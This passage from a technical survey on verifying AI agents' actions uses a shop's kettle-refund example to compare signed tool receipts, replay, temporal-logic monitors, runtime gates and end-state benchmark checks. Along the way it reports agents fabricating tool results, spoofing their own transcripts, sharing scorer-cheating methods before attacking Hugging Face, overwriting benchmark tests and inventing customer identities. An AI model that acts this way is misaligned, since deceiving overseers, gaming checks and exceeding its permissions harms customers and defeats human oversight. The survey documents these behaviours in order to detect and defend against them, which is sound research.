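2. The harness writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the result, the time and a few facts taken from the result, such as a count or a price.
3. It signs the receipt using HMAC, a method that feeds a secret key into the hash along with the data.
4. It passes the result and the receipt's identifier to the model, but never the key.
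5. The model writes its answer and tags each factual claim with the receipt that supports it.
6. A program verifies the signature and compares the claim with the receipt.

The model does not have the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for an `issue_refund` call that never ran. HMAC uses the same key to create and verify a signature, so anyone who can verify a receipt, including the shop, could also forge one. In a dispute with a customer, a receipt signed by the payment service with a private key that only the service holds would be stronger evidence. The customer could verify it with the matching public key.

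The signature in Basu's published formula also covers less than the accompanying text describes. It covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the count or the extracted facts. To detect a change to those, the checker would have to extract them again from the stored result, whose hash the signature covers.

Even a genuine receipt shows only what the tool returned. If the shop's database gives the wrong delivery date for the kettle, the receipt records the wrong date.

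### Replaying a run

"Replay" can mean rechecking the stored records or running the agent again. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) timed both. Rechecking the records took 1.31 milliseconds per run, and running the agent again took 16.88 seconds.

Rerunning a tool call is a good way to check its logged result if the tool always returns the same result for the same arguments. Gurram repeated 10,396 logged calls to simulated tools of this kind and reproduced every result, except for dates that depended on the day of the run. The study's calendar tool could return different results for the same arguments, because several sessions shared one calendar and could change it between calls.

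As with the calendar, an auditor should feed the refund tools' recorded results back to the model and see which call it requests next, rather than run the tools again. A month later, `get_orders` might return a newer order, and a second run of `issue_refund` could pay the customer twice.

The model may still choose differently when replayed. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice at temperature 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token each time, and the two runs received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. A log that shows a refund agent picking order 4417 may therefore be accurate even if the replayed agent picks 4391. A match wouldn't prove that the log is accurate, since a forger could write down the call that the model would probably make.

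### Proving which model ran

If the shop wants evidence that the model version named in the log entry really ran, hardware attestation provides some. A chip computes a hash of the software loaded on the machine and signs it with a key built into the hardware. A verifier then compares that hash with the one for the approved version. In *Technology Innovation Institute*, a Fortune commentary, Aaraj (2026), who heads the institute of that name, argues that attestation would let auditors confirm which software an agent used without relying on the operator's word. The article doesn't report a test.

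Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier confirm that a particular model produced a particular output without repeating the computation, but they are slow. Basu cites one system that needs minutes per query and a report that another is thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can both expose a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but neither evaluates the model's decision. If the approved model chooses the wrong kettle, attestation still confirms that the approved model ran, and a zero-knowledge proof still confirms that it computed `issue_refund(4391, 58)` correctly.

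### Comparing the agent's report with the log

Suppose the agent ends the run by telling the customer: "I've refunded $64 for order 4417 to your card. You have no other kettle orders. The money will arrive within three days." A program or a judge can split this message into claims and look for an entry in the record that supports each one.

| Claim | Relevant log entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a refund of $64 for order 4417 | The harness executed the call, and the payment service accepted it | Supported |
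| The customer has no other kettle orders | `get_orders` returned orders 4417 and 4391 | Contradicted |
| The money will arrive within three days | No tool returned a delivery time | No evidence |

The comparison has to include the returned result as well as the call. If the payment service had returned an error, the log would still contain an `issue_refund` entry, but the agent's claim would be false. Gurram's agents sometimes reported results from tools they had never called. Gurram also points to two other studies from 2026, *ToolFailBench* and *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, which examine what agents claim after a tool fails.

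Basu tested the receipt system on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, inserting a false claim into an otherwise correct answer in 1,200 of them. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never ran, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts. It also flagged 4% of the correct answers. Asking the model the same question twice and looking for differences needs no log, but it caught only 38% of the references to tool calls that never ran.

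The system missed 5.8% of the invented calls, which is surprising because looking up a receipt is an exact operation. Some of the misses may come from linking sentences to receipts, since models followed the tagging instructions only about 85% to 92% of the time. The inserted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the errors agents make in real use.

A report can also cite genuine records that belong to a different run. The refund agent might give a customer the real refund number from someone else's order. To detect such mismatches, Hu and colleagues tie each claim to its exact position in the answer, the supporting passage, the source version and the preceding sequence of events. They swapped these parts between runs and sources 1,280 times, and their verifier detected 1,275 of the swaps. Storing a citation and a trace separately exposed only 18% of the claims moved into the wrong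 run. Giving both the same run number raised this to 23%, and the full method reached 99%.

This test establishes where a claim came from but not whether the evidence supports it. Hu and colleagues also wrote 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their sources to pass a word-overlap rule, and the system accepted all 16. A better rule, which also checked for conflicts between claim and source, had a false acceptance rate of 7.3% on 384 independently assessed pairs. The method assumes that the software recording the run is trustworthy.

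Where there are no receipts, a program can check the wording of the trace for signs of a false report. *RECEIPT* (2026) includes such a detector as a comparison method. It learns from runs that a separate verifier has labelled as true or false successes, giving more weight to words that are frequent in one trace and rare in the others. The detector still needs a reliable verifier to label its training examples. It also estimates whether a whole run resembles earlier false successes, so it can't identify a missing `issue_refund` call as proof.

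### Records and motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an outside team could establish from the records.

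OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The records showed that about 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these described ways to cheat the test's automated scorer, and agents also assigned work to one another. About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

METR had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, so METR estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of what agents did there. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and tested its method against 20 exact times that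 OpenAI retrieved.

Some entries were false when the system wrote them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had caused the transcript to show a different tool call from the one that ran. In one case, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would have preserved this false entry without revealing the problem. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. It also could not rule out changes to the message board before OpenAI copied it, although it considered them unlikely.

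METR was more cautious about the motive, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. This fits what the agents wrote. Many were convinced that their tasks were impossible and that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained each answer. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented that check. The records can show that agents wrote about such a check, but their reason for attacking can only be inferred from those messages and their chains of thought.

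The length of the transcripts made this interpretation harder. Many ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. These used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

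## Checking actions against rules

A log can show that the refund agent called `issue_refund`, but determining whether the agent had permission to call it at that point requires a rule. Many of the shop's rules concern the order of actions. For example, a supervisor must approve any refund above $50 before the agent makes it. A program can enforce such a rule once someone has written it precisely enough to apply to each event in turn.

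### The approval rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 use it, more than use any other formal method. For the approval rule, two kinds of event matter:

- a: a supervisor's approval arrives.
- r: the agent requests a refund above $50.

The rule is then

¬r W a

where ¬ means "not" and W ("weak until") means that the left side must hold until the right side occurs. "Weak" allows for runs in which no approval ever arrives. They satisfy the rule as long as they contain no large refund.

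Temporal logic usually describes systems that run forever, but an agent's run ends. Dantas and colleagues therefore use a version for finite traces, in which anything that must happen "eventually" has to happen before the last event. For example, the rule G(r → F m), where G means "always" and F means "eventually", requires a message to the customer (m) at some point after every large refund (r). A monitor cannot report a breach of this rule until the run is over, because the agent might still send the message, so the rule cannot be used to block an action. The approval rule can, because a monitor can report an unapproved refund as soon as the agent requests it.

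### The rule as an automaton

To turn the formula into a monitor, work out what the rest of the trace must satisfy after each event. Once an approval arrives, the formula requires nothing more. If a large refund comes first, nothing later can repair the breach. Any other event leaves the requirement unchanged. This gives an automaton with three states:

| Current state | After a | After r | After any other event |
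|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor starts in Waiting and reads the correct refund run as follows:

1. `get_orders` returns both kettle orders. The state stays Waiting.
2. `get_policy` returns the refund policy. The state stays Waiting.
3. `request_approval` returns the supervisor's approval of $64 for order 4417. The state becomes Approved.
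4. The agent requests `issue_refund` for order 4417 and $64. The state stays Approved, so the harness executes the call.
5. The agent writes to the customer. The run ends without a violation.

The third event counts as *a* only because the supervisor agreed. If the monitor treated the request as an approval, an agent could ask, receive a refusal and issue the refund anyway.

### Tying the approval to the refund

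Suppose the agent then requests a second refund, $58 for order 4391. The monitor is still in the Approved state, so it allows the call, although the supervisor approved only the refund for order 4417. The monitor applied the formula correctly, but the formula does not mention orders or amounts.

A better rule applies to every order o and every amount x above $50:

¬refund(o, x) W approve(o, x)

The three-state automaton cannot enforce this because it has nowhere to store an order number. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, name such data-dependent properties as a limit of temporal logic. An ordinary program can enforce the rule by keeping a list of approvals:

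1. When a supervisor approves amount x for order o, add the pair (o, x) to the list.
2. When the agent requests a refund above $50, look for its order and amount on the list. If the pair is missing, block the call.
3. If the pair is there, allow the call and remove the pair from the list.

The refund for order 4417 uses up the only pair, (4417, 64), so the program blocks the refund for order 4391. Removing the pair also prevents a second refund of $64 for order 4417, which the formula alone would allow.

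The agent could still split the $64 into two refunds of $32, neither of which needs approval. To prevent this, the program would have to add up the refunds for each order. The policy does not specify whether the $50 limit applies to each refund or to the total, so the shop has to decide.

### Translating a policy into rules

Most policies exist only as prose, and developers increasingly ask a language model to translate them into formulas. For the approval rule, a model might write the well-formed formula G(r → F a), which requires an approval at some point after each large refund. This formula rejects the correct run, where the approval came first, and accepts a run where the agent pays the refund and gets approval later. Running both traces through the monitor would expose the mistake.

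Dantas and colleagues take their range for translations that kept their meaning, 24.8% to 34.2%, from Planetarium, a benchmark for the Planning Domain Definition Language. GPT-4o kept the meaning in 24.8% of translations, although it wrote valid syntax in 96.1%, and the best fine-tuned model kept the meaning in 34.2%. These figures cover planning problems rather than company policies, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so they do not predict how often a current model would mistranslate the refund policy. Several studies of translation into temporal logic found valid syntax in more than 90% of translations, but none reported an error rate for meaning below 10% in open-ended domains.

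*Think Before You Act* (2026) gives an example of such a translation in JevAct, a gate that checks an agent's actions before they execute. Claude Opus 4.6 first turns a policy into Python code, yes-or-no questions and a formula that combines the answers. The formula is needed because some policies don't require every condition to hold. For example, an airline's policy allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, but a plain list of questions would require all four.

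In a telecom policy, the model initially turned the step "enable roaming" into a condition that also counted as settled if the user was not travelling. As a result, the step looked settled even when nobody had asked about travel. The developers fixed this by telling the model that a condition nobody has discussed remains open.

The developers also dropped 17 of the 86 airline-policy questions because, on each one, the gate's judge confidently reported violations in more than 10% of a tool's logged calls. This reduces false rejections, but they did not use labels showing which calls were wrong, so the filter could also remove a question that detects a common fault.

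### Checking the workflow before deployment

Some agents follow a fixed workflow, which developers write as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and each edge shows which step may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts this graph from four popular agent frameworks and checks it without running the agent.

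One of its checks looks for paths to a sensitive tool that avoid human review. It deletes every human-review node and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, the program reports the path it found.

To check rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with an automaton. It searches pairs of a node and a monitor state, starting with the entry node and the state Waiting. At each edge, it moves to the next node and updates the monitor state. If it reaches a pair whose state is Violated, some path through the graph breaks the rule. The number of pairs is the number of nodes times the number of states, so the search finishes even if loops give the graph infinitely many paths.

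In the shop's workflow, refunds of $50 or less can skip the supervisor, so the graph has an edge that leads directly to `issue_refund`. The graph doesn't include refund amounts, so Agentproof would report this edge as a path around the review. The shop could create separate nodes for small and large refunds, but the check would then depend on the workflow sending each refund to the right node.

Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows they built themselves. They found structural defects, such as dead ends, in 27% and missing human review in 55%. These results show that the program can find such faults, but they don't measure how common the faults are in real software. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second.

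A ReAct agent has no such fixed order, since the model can choose any tool at any turn, so its graph always contains a path to an unapproved refund. One alternative is to make the model write a complete plan first. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks such a plan with Dafny, an automated program verifier. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. For each step in the plan, the verifier uses the results stated in the contracts of earlier calls to test whether the step is possible and permitted. The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts state. Soteria also enforces its rules while the plan runs.

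### Checking each action before it executes

A runtime monitor can work without a fixed graph or a complete plan, but it must control every tool call, because it cannot stop a call that bypasses it, such as a refund.

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for such rules and a program that intercepts actions in the LangChain framework. A rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the kettle, the trigger would be a request for `issue_refund`, the condition would be that the approval list lacks this order and amount, and the response would be to block the call. Developers can write the condition as code or ask a language model to write it, which brings back the risk of mistranslation.

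JevAct checks only calls that change something and attempts to give up or hand the customer to a person. For a call such as `issue_refund`, it works in three steps:

1. Code compares the arguments with earlier tool results and reports any violation in dates, amounts or counts.
2. A separate model, Kev, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the user confirmed the details. Kev gives a probability for each answer, and the gate counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.
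3. The gate flags the call if the code found a violation or the answers do not satisfy the formula.

The agent receives the reasons for a rejection and can try again. After two rejections, the harness executes the next proposal without checking it. JevAct can therefore improve an agent's decisions but cannot guarantee that the agent follows the policy.

*VerAct* (Nguyen) separates the two jobs more strictly, with a language model proposing each action and a symbolic program deciding whether it satisfies the constraints. When language models did the verification instead, performance fell by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of their errors and arithmetic for 33.5%. Checking the approval rule involves both time and arithmetic, since the checker must know what came first and whether the amount exceeds $50.

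### Checking finished traces

A program can also run the same automaton over a finished trace, if the log is complete and accurate. A checker then has the full conversation and can examine requirements that are too vague or too slow to test during the run.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses language models to judge whether a trace followed them. They applied it to 424 customer service traces. In one, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones and received full marks from the benchmark, but AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100.

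Four of the violations AgentPex reported were messages to the customer that also contained a tool call, which the airline's policy forbids. This rule has a practical purpose, since Gurram's harness skipped tool calls that arrived with a final answer. AgentPex also marked the agent down for not looking up the bookings again after the cancellation. A language model had predicted that step as part of a plan for the task, so skipping it did not necessarily break the airline's policy.

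Before a run, Lean4Agent uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs, to check that the workflow graph is well formed and that earlier steps establish everything later steps need. This proof assumes that the model can complete each step correctly. After the run, Lean4Agent tests that assumption by checking each step's result in the trace with Lean, Python programs or a judge, and locates any step that failed.

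Wang and colleagues report that workflows that passed the pre-run check outperformed those that failed it by 14.80% on 50 hard programming problems and by 9.07% on 100 questions about research papers. A language model wrote the workflows, so those that passed may also have been better written in other ways.

| When the check runs | What it needs | What a pass can guarantee | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
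| Before deployment (Agentproof) | A fixed workflow graph | No path in the graph breaks the rule | Amounts and other data; later changes to the graph |
| Before each action (AgentSpec, JevAct, VerAct) | Control over every tool call and access to current records | The executed action satisfies the rule, if code decides and a rejection always stops the call | Violations that only become clear later in the run |
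| After the run (AgentPex, Lean4Agent) | A complete and accurate trace | This run satisfied the rule, if code decides | Nothing that code can test, but any harm has already happened |

A judge offers no such guarantee at any stage, because it can misread the conversation or the rule.

### What happens after a block

An agent can satisfy the approval rule by refusing every refund. Dantas and colleagues therefore favour the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. They highlight a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left this rate below 5% in most settings, which they attribute to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block.

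The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different explanation. It tested two small models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Each model worked alone, then with a planner and a verifier, and then with a verifier that also had the policy's rules. Every combination ran three times, for 2,970 runs in all. The table compares the models alone with those checked against the policy.

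| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, policy verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero when nothing blocked the agents, so blocking cannot have caused the low rate. The verifier changed overall success by at most 3.4 percentage points.

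Most violations in retail involved identifiers that the agent had invented. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted the invented identity, and the agent used it to complete the task. That run had no verifier, but the verifier might well have allowed the same call. Its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because an agent must search before it can verify an identity.

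The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The study's audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% figure unless the verifier and the audit counted different violations. The audit may also have been too strict, because it counted any identifier that did not come from retrieved data as a violation. Read literally, that rule would include an email address the customer had just typed. Sah and colleagues cross-checked the audit's labels with a language model.

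Agents recovered poorly after a rejection. With the policy verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline tasks and 17% of the retail tasks in which the verifier or a tool error had interrupted it. However, these agents also failed most tasks without interruptions. Across both designs with a verifier, they succeeded in 21.3% of runs with no rejection or tool error and 18.7% of runs with rejections only. After three rejections in one turn, the harness executed the last rejected proposal anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

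The clearest drawback of the two designs with a planner and verifier was that they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the model alone. Because both designs included a planner, the study does not show how much of the increase the verifier caused.

Sah and colleagues propose that a program reject any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. This would stop an agent from using an invented order number, but not from refunding the wrong item if that item's identifier had appeared in an earlier result.

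Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", the lowest of their four levels, because it comes from one study in one simulated domain. This rating means they expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. Seven of their nine main claims have the same rating, including the Planetarium result and the claim that runtime enforcement can achieve full compliance. The review also has gaps. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search, they found ten eligible studies that they had missed.

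### Systems that report gains

Blocking an action harms task performance less when the agent has a permitted action to take instead. Agent-C, one of the systems in the review, enforces rules on sequences of calls through constrained decoding, using a logic solver to identify tokens that would break a rule. According to Dantas and colleagues, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

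VerAct completed 80.1% of tasks without violating a constraint in 28,080 runs with four models, compared with 15.4% for guardrails that a language model had written as code. The result covers only the constraints in the symbolic program, so an agent could still have broken a rule that nobody encoded.

JevAct's results are less uniform. On telecom support tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The telecom version also stops agents from giving up before they have tried every required step, so much of the gain may come from persistence rather than preventing forbidden actions. When a different model played the customer, the improvement disappeared. On airline tasks, four of six agents solved more tasks in all three attempts and two solved fewer.

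A smaller experiment on the airline tasks tested which parts of JevAct helped GPT-4.1. The agent solved 50% of tasks without the gate and 72% with the full gate. It solved 68% with only the code checks and 57.1% with only Kev's questions. When every call was flagged once without being checked, it solved 50%. This suggests that GPT-4.1 benefited from the content of the checks and not just from a second attempt, although each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, an automatic second attempt helped as much as the full gate.

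JevAct also worked with ordinary language models as judges, which seems to conflict with Nguyen's finding that such models make poor verifiers. The results probably differ because JevAct uses code for dates and arithmetic and uses the judge only for narrow questions about the conversation.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* uses similar feedback in a robotic system. A logic-based verifier reports why a plan is unsafe, so that the model can repair the plan instead of generating another without that information.

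### What the customer wanted

Like the type check, the rule check cannot catch a refund for the wrong kettle order if both orders qualify. Suppose order 4391 is also within the 30-day limit, and the agent gets a supervisor's approval for the $58 refund and issues it. This follows every rule in the shop's policy, but the customer wanted a refund for order 4417.

JevAct reports many errors of this kind. Of 260 labelled calls from airline and telecom development runs, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those failed none of the compiled questions. The paper explains that the questions represent the policy and not the user's request, even though the compiler was also instructed to ask what the user wanted.

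A checker could derive an extra rule from each request, much as AgentPex predicts a plan for each task. In the kettle example, the rule would let the agent refund only order 4417. But a language model would have to write that rule, and it could misread the customer's message just as the agent did.

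## Checking the result

An outcome check can catch a refund for the wrong kettle order, but only if someone has stated what the result should be. It can compare the end state with an expected state, run tests on the agent's output, or use a language model to judge the result.

### Comparing the end state

For the kettle refund, the payment records should gain one credit of $64 for order 4417 to the original card, with no other change. A program can check this in three steps:

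1. Copy the records before the run.
2. Add the expected credit to the copy.
3. After the run, compare the real records with the copy and report any difference.

A $58 credit for order 4391 fails, and so does a correct refund followed by a second one. Two refunds of $32 also fail, because the copy contains a single credit. The agent can look up the policy before or after the orders, since neither lookup changes the records.

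Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used this kind of comparison to score customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools that read and change a database. Each task comes with a list of the correct changes, which the agent cannot read. The score for a run is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise each is 0.

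In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and mention both 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

This method requires the complete expected state in advance, so each task must have only one correct outcome. For this reason, Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's preferences into the instructions. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 model and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities. Live requests don't come with a list of correct database changes, so a shop can use this check more easily in testing.

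*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that when a task has several acceptable end states, the check should accept all of them. It also recommends checking parts of the state that the agent should have left alone. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate nine simulated apps, tests for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

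The comparison misses side effects outside the records it covers. If the shop stores approvals in another system, an unapproved refund passes the check. An agent could also read another customer's address and mention it in a message without changing any record. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a full score may still have failed, since it might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

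*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right end state by breaking the procedure. It found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes on τ-bench, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). Sharma and colleagues found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that got full marks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. These figures don't show how many runs were harmful. In Sharma and colleagues' wider set of Claude traces, most violations were messages that combined text with a tool call.

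### Credit for doing nothing

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an order that arrived 41 days ago, and the policy forbids it. The correct end state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that crashes before its first tool call would pass a check of the end state.

Zhu and colleagues found this problem in τ-bench, where 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks are intentionally impossible. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, an agent could pass by copying the entire database into its message, because the check searched only for certain text. In the kettle example, the shop could check that the message gives the correct reason for the refusal and that the trace contains the order lookup.

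Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity, meaning that a positive result did not reliably indicate success. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files inside a password-protected archive and score 100% without solving any task. Benchmarks can also understate success. On OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's measured success on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. These findings describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025.

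### Running tests

A test specifies part of the required result rather than the complete end state. For the kettle, one test might require that the credits for order 4417 add up to $64. An agent that also refunded order 4391 would pass this test, so the shop would need a second test to check for other credits.

SWE-bench applies this method to software. Each task gives the agent a bug report or feature request from a real open-source project and the project's code as it was before a human developer dealt with the request. After the agent changes the code, the benchmark runs two sets of tests:

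- Tests that failed on the original code and should pass once the problem is solved.
- Regression tests that passed before the change and should still pass.

The agent does not see the tests, and its change must pass all of them. The benchmark takes the tests from the human developer's solution, so someone must already have solved the problem. Side effects that no test covers, such as slower code or a fault in a rarely used function, go unnoticed.

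Tests written for one solution can reject another that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human reviewers had already screened for such faults. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

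The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the sample:

- 35.5% had tests that required details of one particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description did not request. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
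- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it selected because its model often failed them. The 59.4% corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Selecting by failure also makes the audit better at finding overly strict tests than overly lenient ones. Zhu and colleagues cite separate research in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution.

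OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the human solutions or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not specify. A pass on such a problem may reflect what the model had memorised more than its ability to program.

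OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after the audit it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%).

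The reviews differed most on how often tests were so incomplete that they could pass an unfinished solution. This was the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find faults that the filter had missed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of every task, in which 15% to 24% were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

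The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731. The AI-assisted review flagged 200 tasks as broken, which leaves 531, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the flagged ones. Some had lenient tests. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

### Asking the maintainers

A code change that passes a correct set of tests may still be rejected by a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

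Maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed each model's approval rate as a percentage of this human baseline. After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

Some rejected changes had poor style or did not follow the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had accepted faulty work. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer could respond to feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what these models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

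The maintainers rarely disagreed with the tests when a change had failed. METR gave them 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected change on only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. METR's sample was also small, and its maintainers could reject a working change for poor quality.

### Judges and verifying agents

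A judge can assess a result with just a task description and something to read, without a complete expected state or a set of tests. But if it reads only the conversation, it cannot determine whether $64 reached the customer's card. A reference answer that omits the relevant facts doesn't help, as with the judges Gurram compared with a validator.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that gathers its own evidence. For the kettle refund, it would work like this:

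1. A model turns the task into conditions for success. It does not read the agent's account or the finished work, so the agent cannot persuade it to accept an easier goal.
2. Another model looks for ways to meet the conditions without completing the task, and for correct results that the conditions would reject.
3. Other models propose a procedure for checking each condition, run it, and review the evidence.
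4. An ordinary program combines the findings into a verdict.

Each condition specifies the kind of evidence it needs. "The original card received one $64 credit" requires evidence from the world, such as the payment service's records. A log entry showing that `issue_refund` returned "accepted" would not be enough, because it is evidence from the run's record. If the result is based only on such entries, or if a check crashes, the system does not give a pass. Sun and colleagues still call the system fallible, because language models choose the conditions and review the evidence.

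The system was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Each task had five recorded runs, and the system had to choose the best one. The choice mattered for 36 tasks, where some runs had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. The system chose a passing run on 30 of these, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts.

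The scoring may have favoured the new system. When the new system ranked several runs equally, it received credit if any of them had passed, and a system with only a few possible verdicts is likely to produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores. Certifying a run took tens of minutes, whereas producing one took about three.

The six failures had three causes, each behind two of them:

- The system verified a faulty run by comparing it with data that the agent itself had produced. In the kettle example, this would be like confirming the refund amount from the agent's own notes.
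- It rejected the only correct run because it read one clause of the task too literally.
- It could not run the decisive check. One task required an image-segmentation model that did not work in the verification environment.

The system also found a fault that the benchmark's tests had missed. The task was to write fast code to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector. The benchmark's correctness tests reused one random seed, so they covered only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a 2 × 2 matrix for which the code returned a wrong eigenvector. Sun and colleagues describe the solution as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited the scoring method. A stress test during the run had already exposed a failure of this kind, but the agent kept the faulty code. It is less clear whether the agent did so to exploit the benchmark.

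A verifying agent needs a complete task description and access to the relevant part of the world. If the description of a refund task doesn't forbid other refunds, the verifier may never look for them. It can also miss side effects outside the environment it inspects. Sun and colleagues' verifier worked from a captured copy of the files with no network access, so it could not have confirmed a payment at an outside bank.

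### The chance that a passed result is correct

A short formula gives the chance that a passed result is correct. Let p be the agent's success rate, a the share of correct results that the check accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Since a is 1 minus the false rejection rate, the formula uses both kinds of error:

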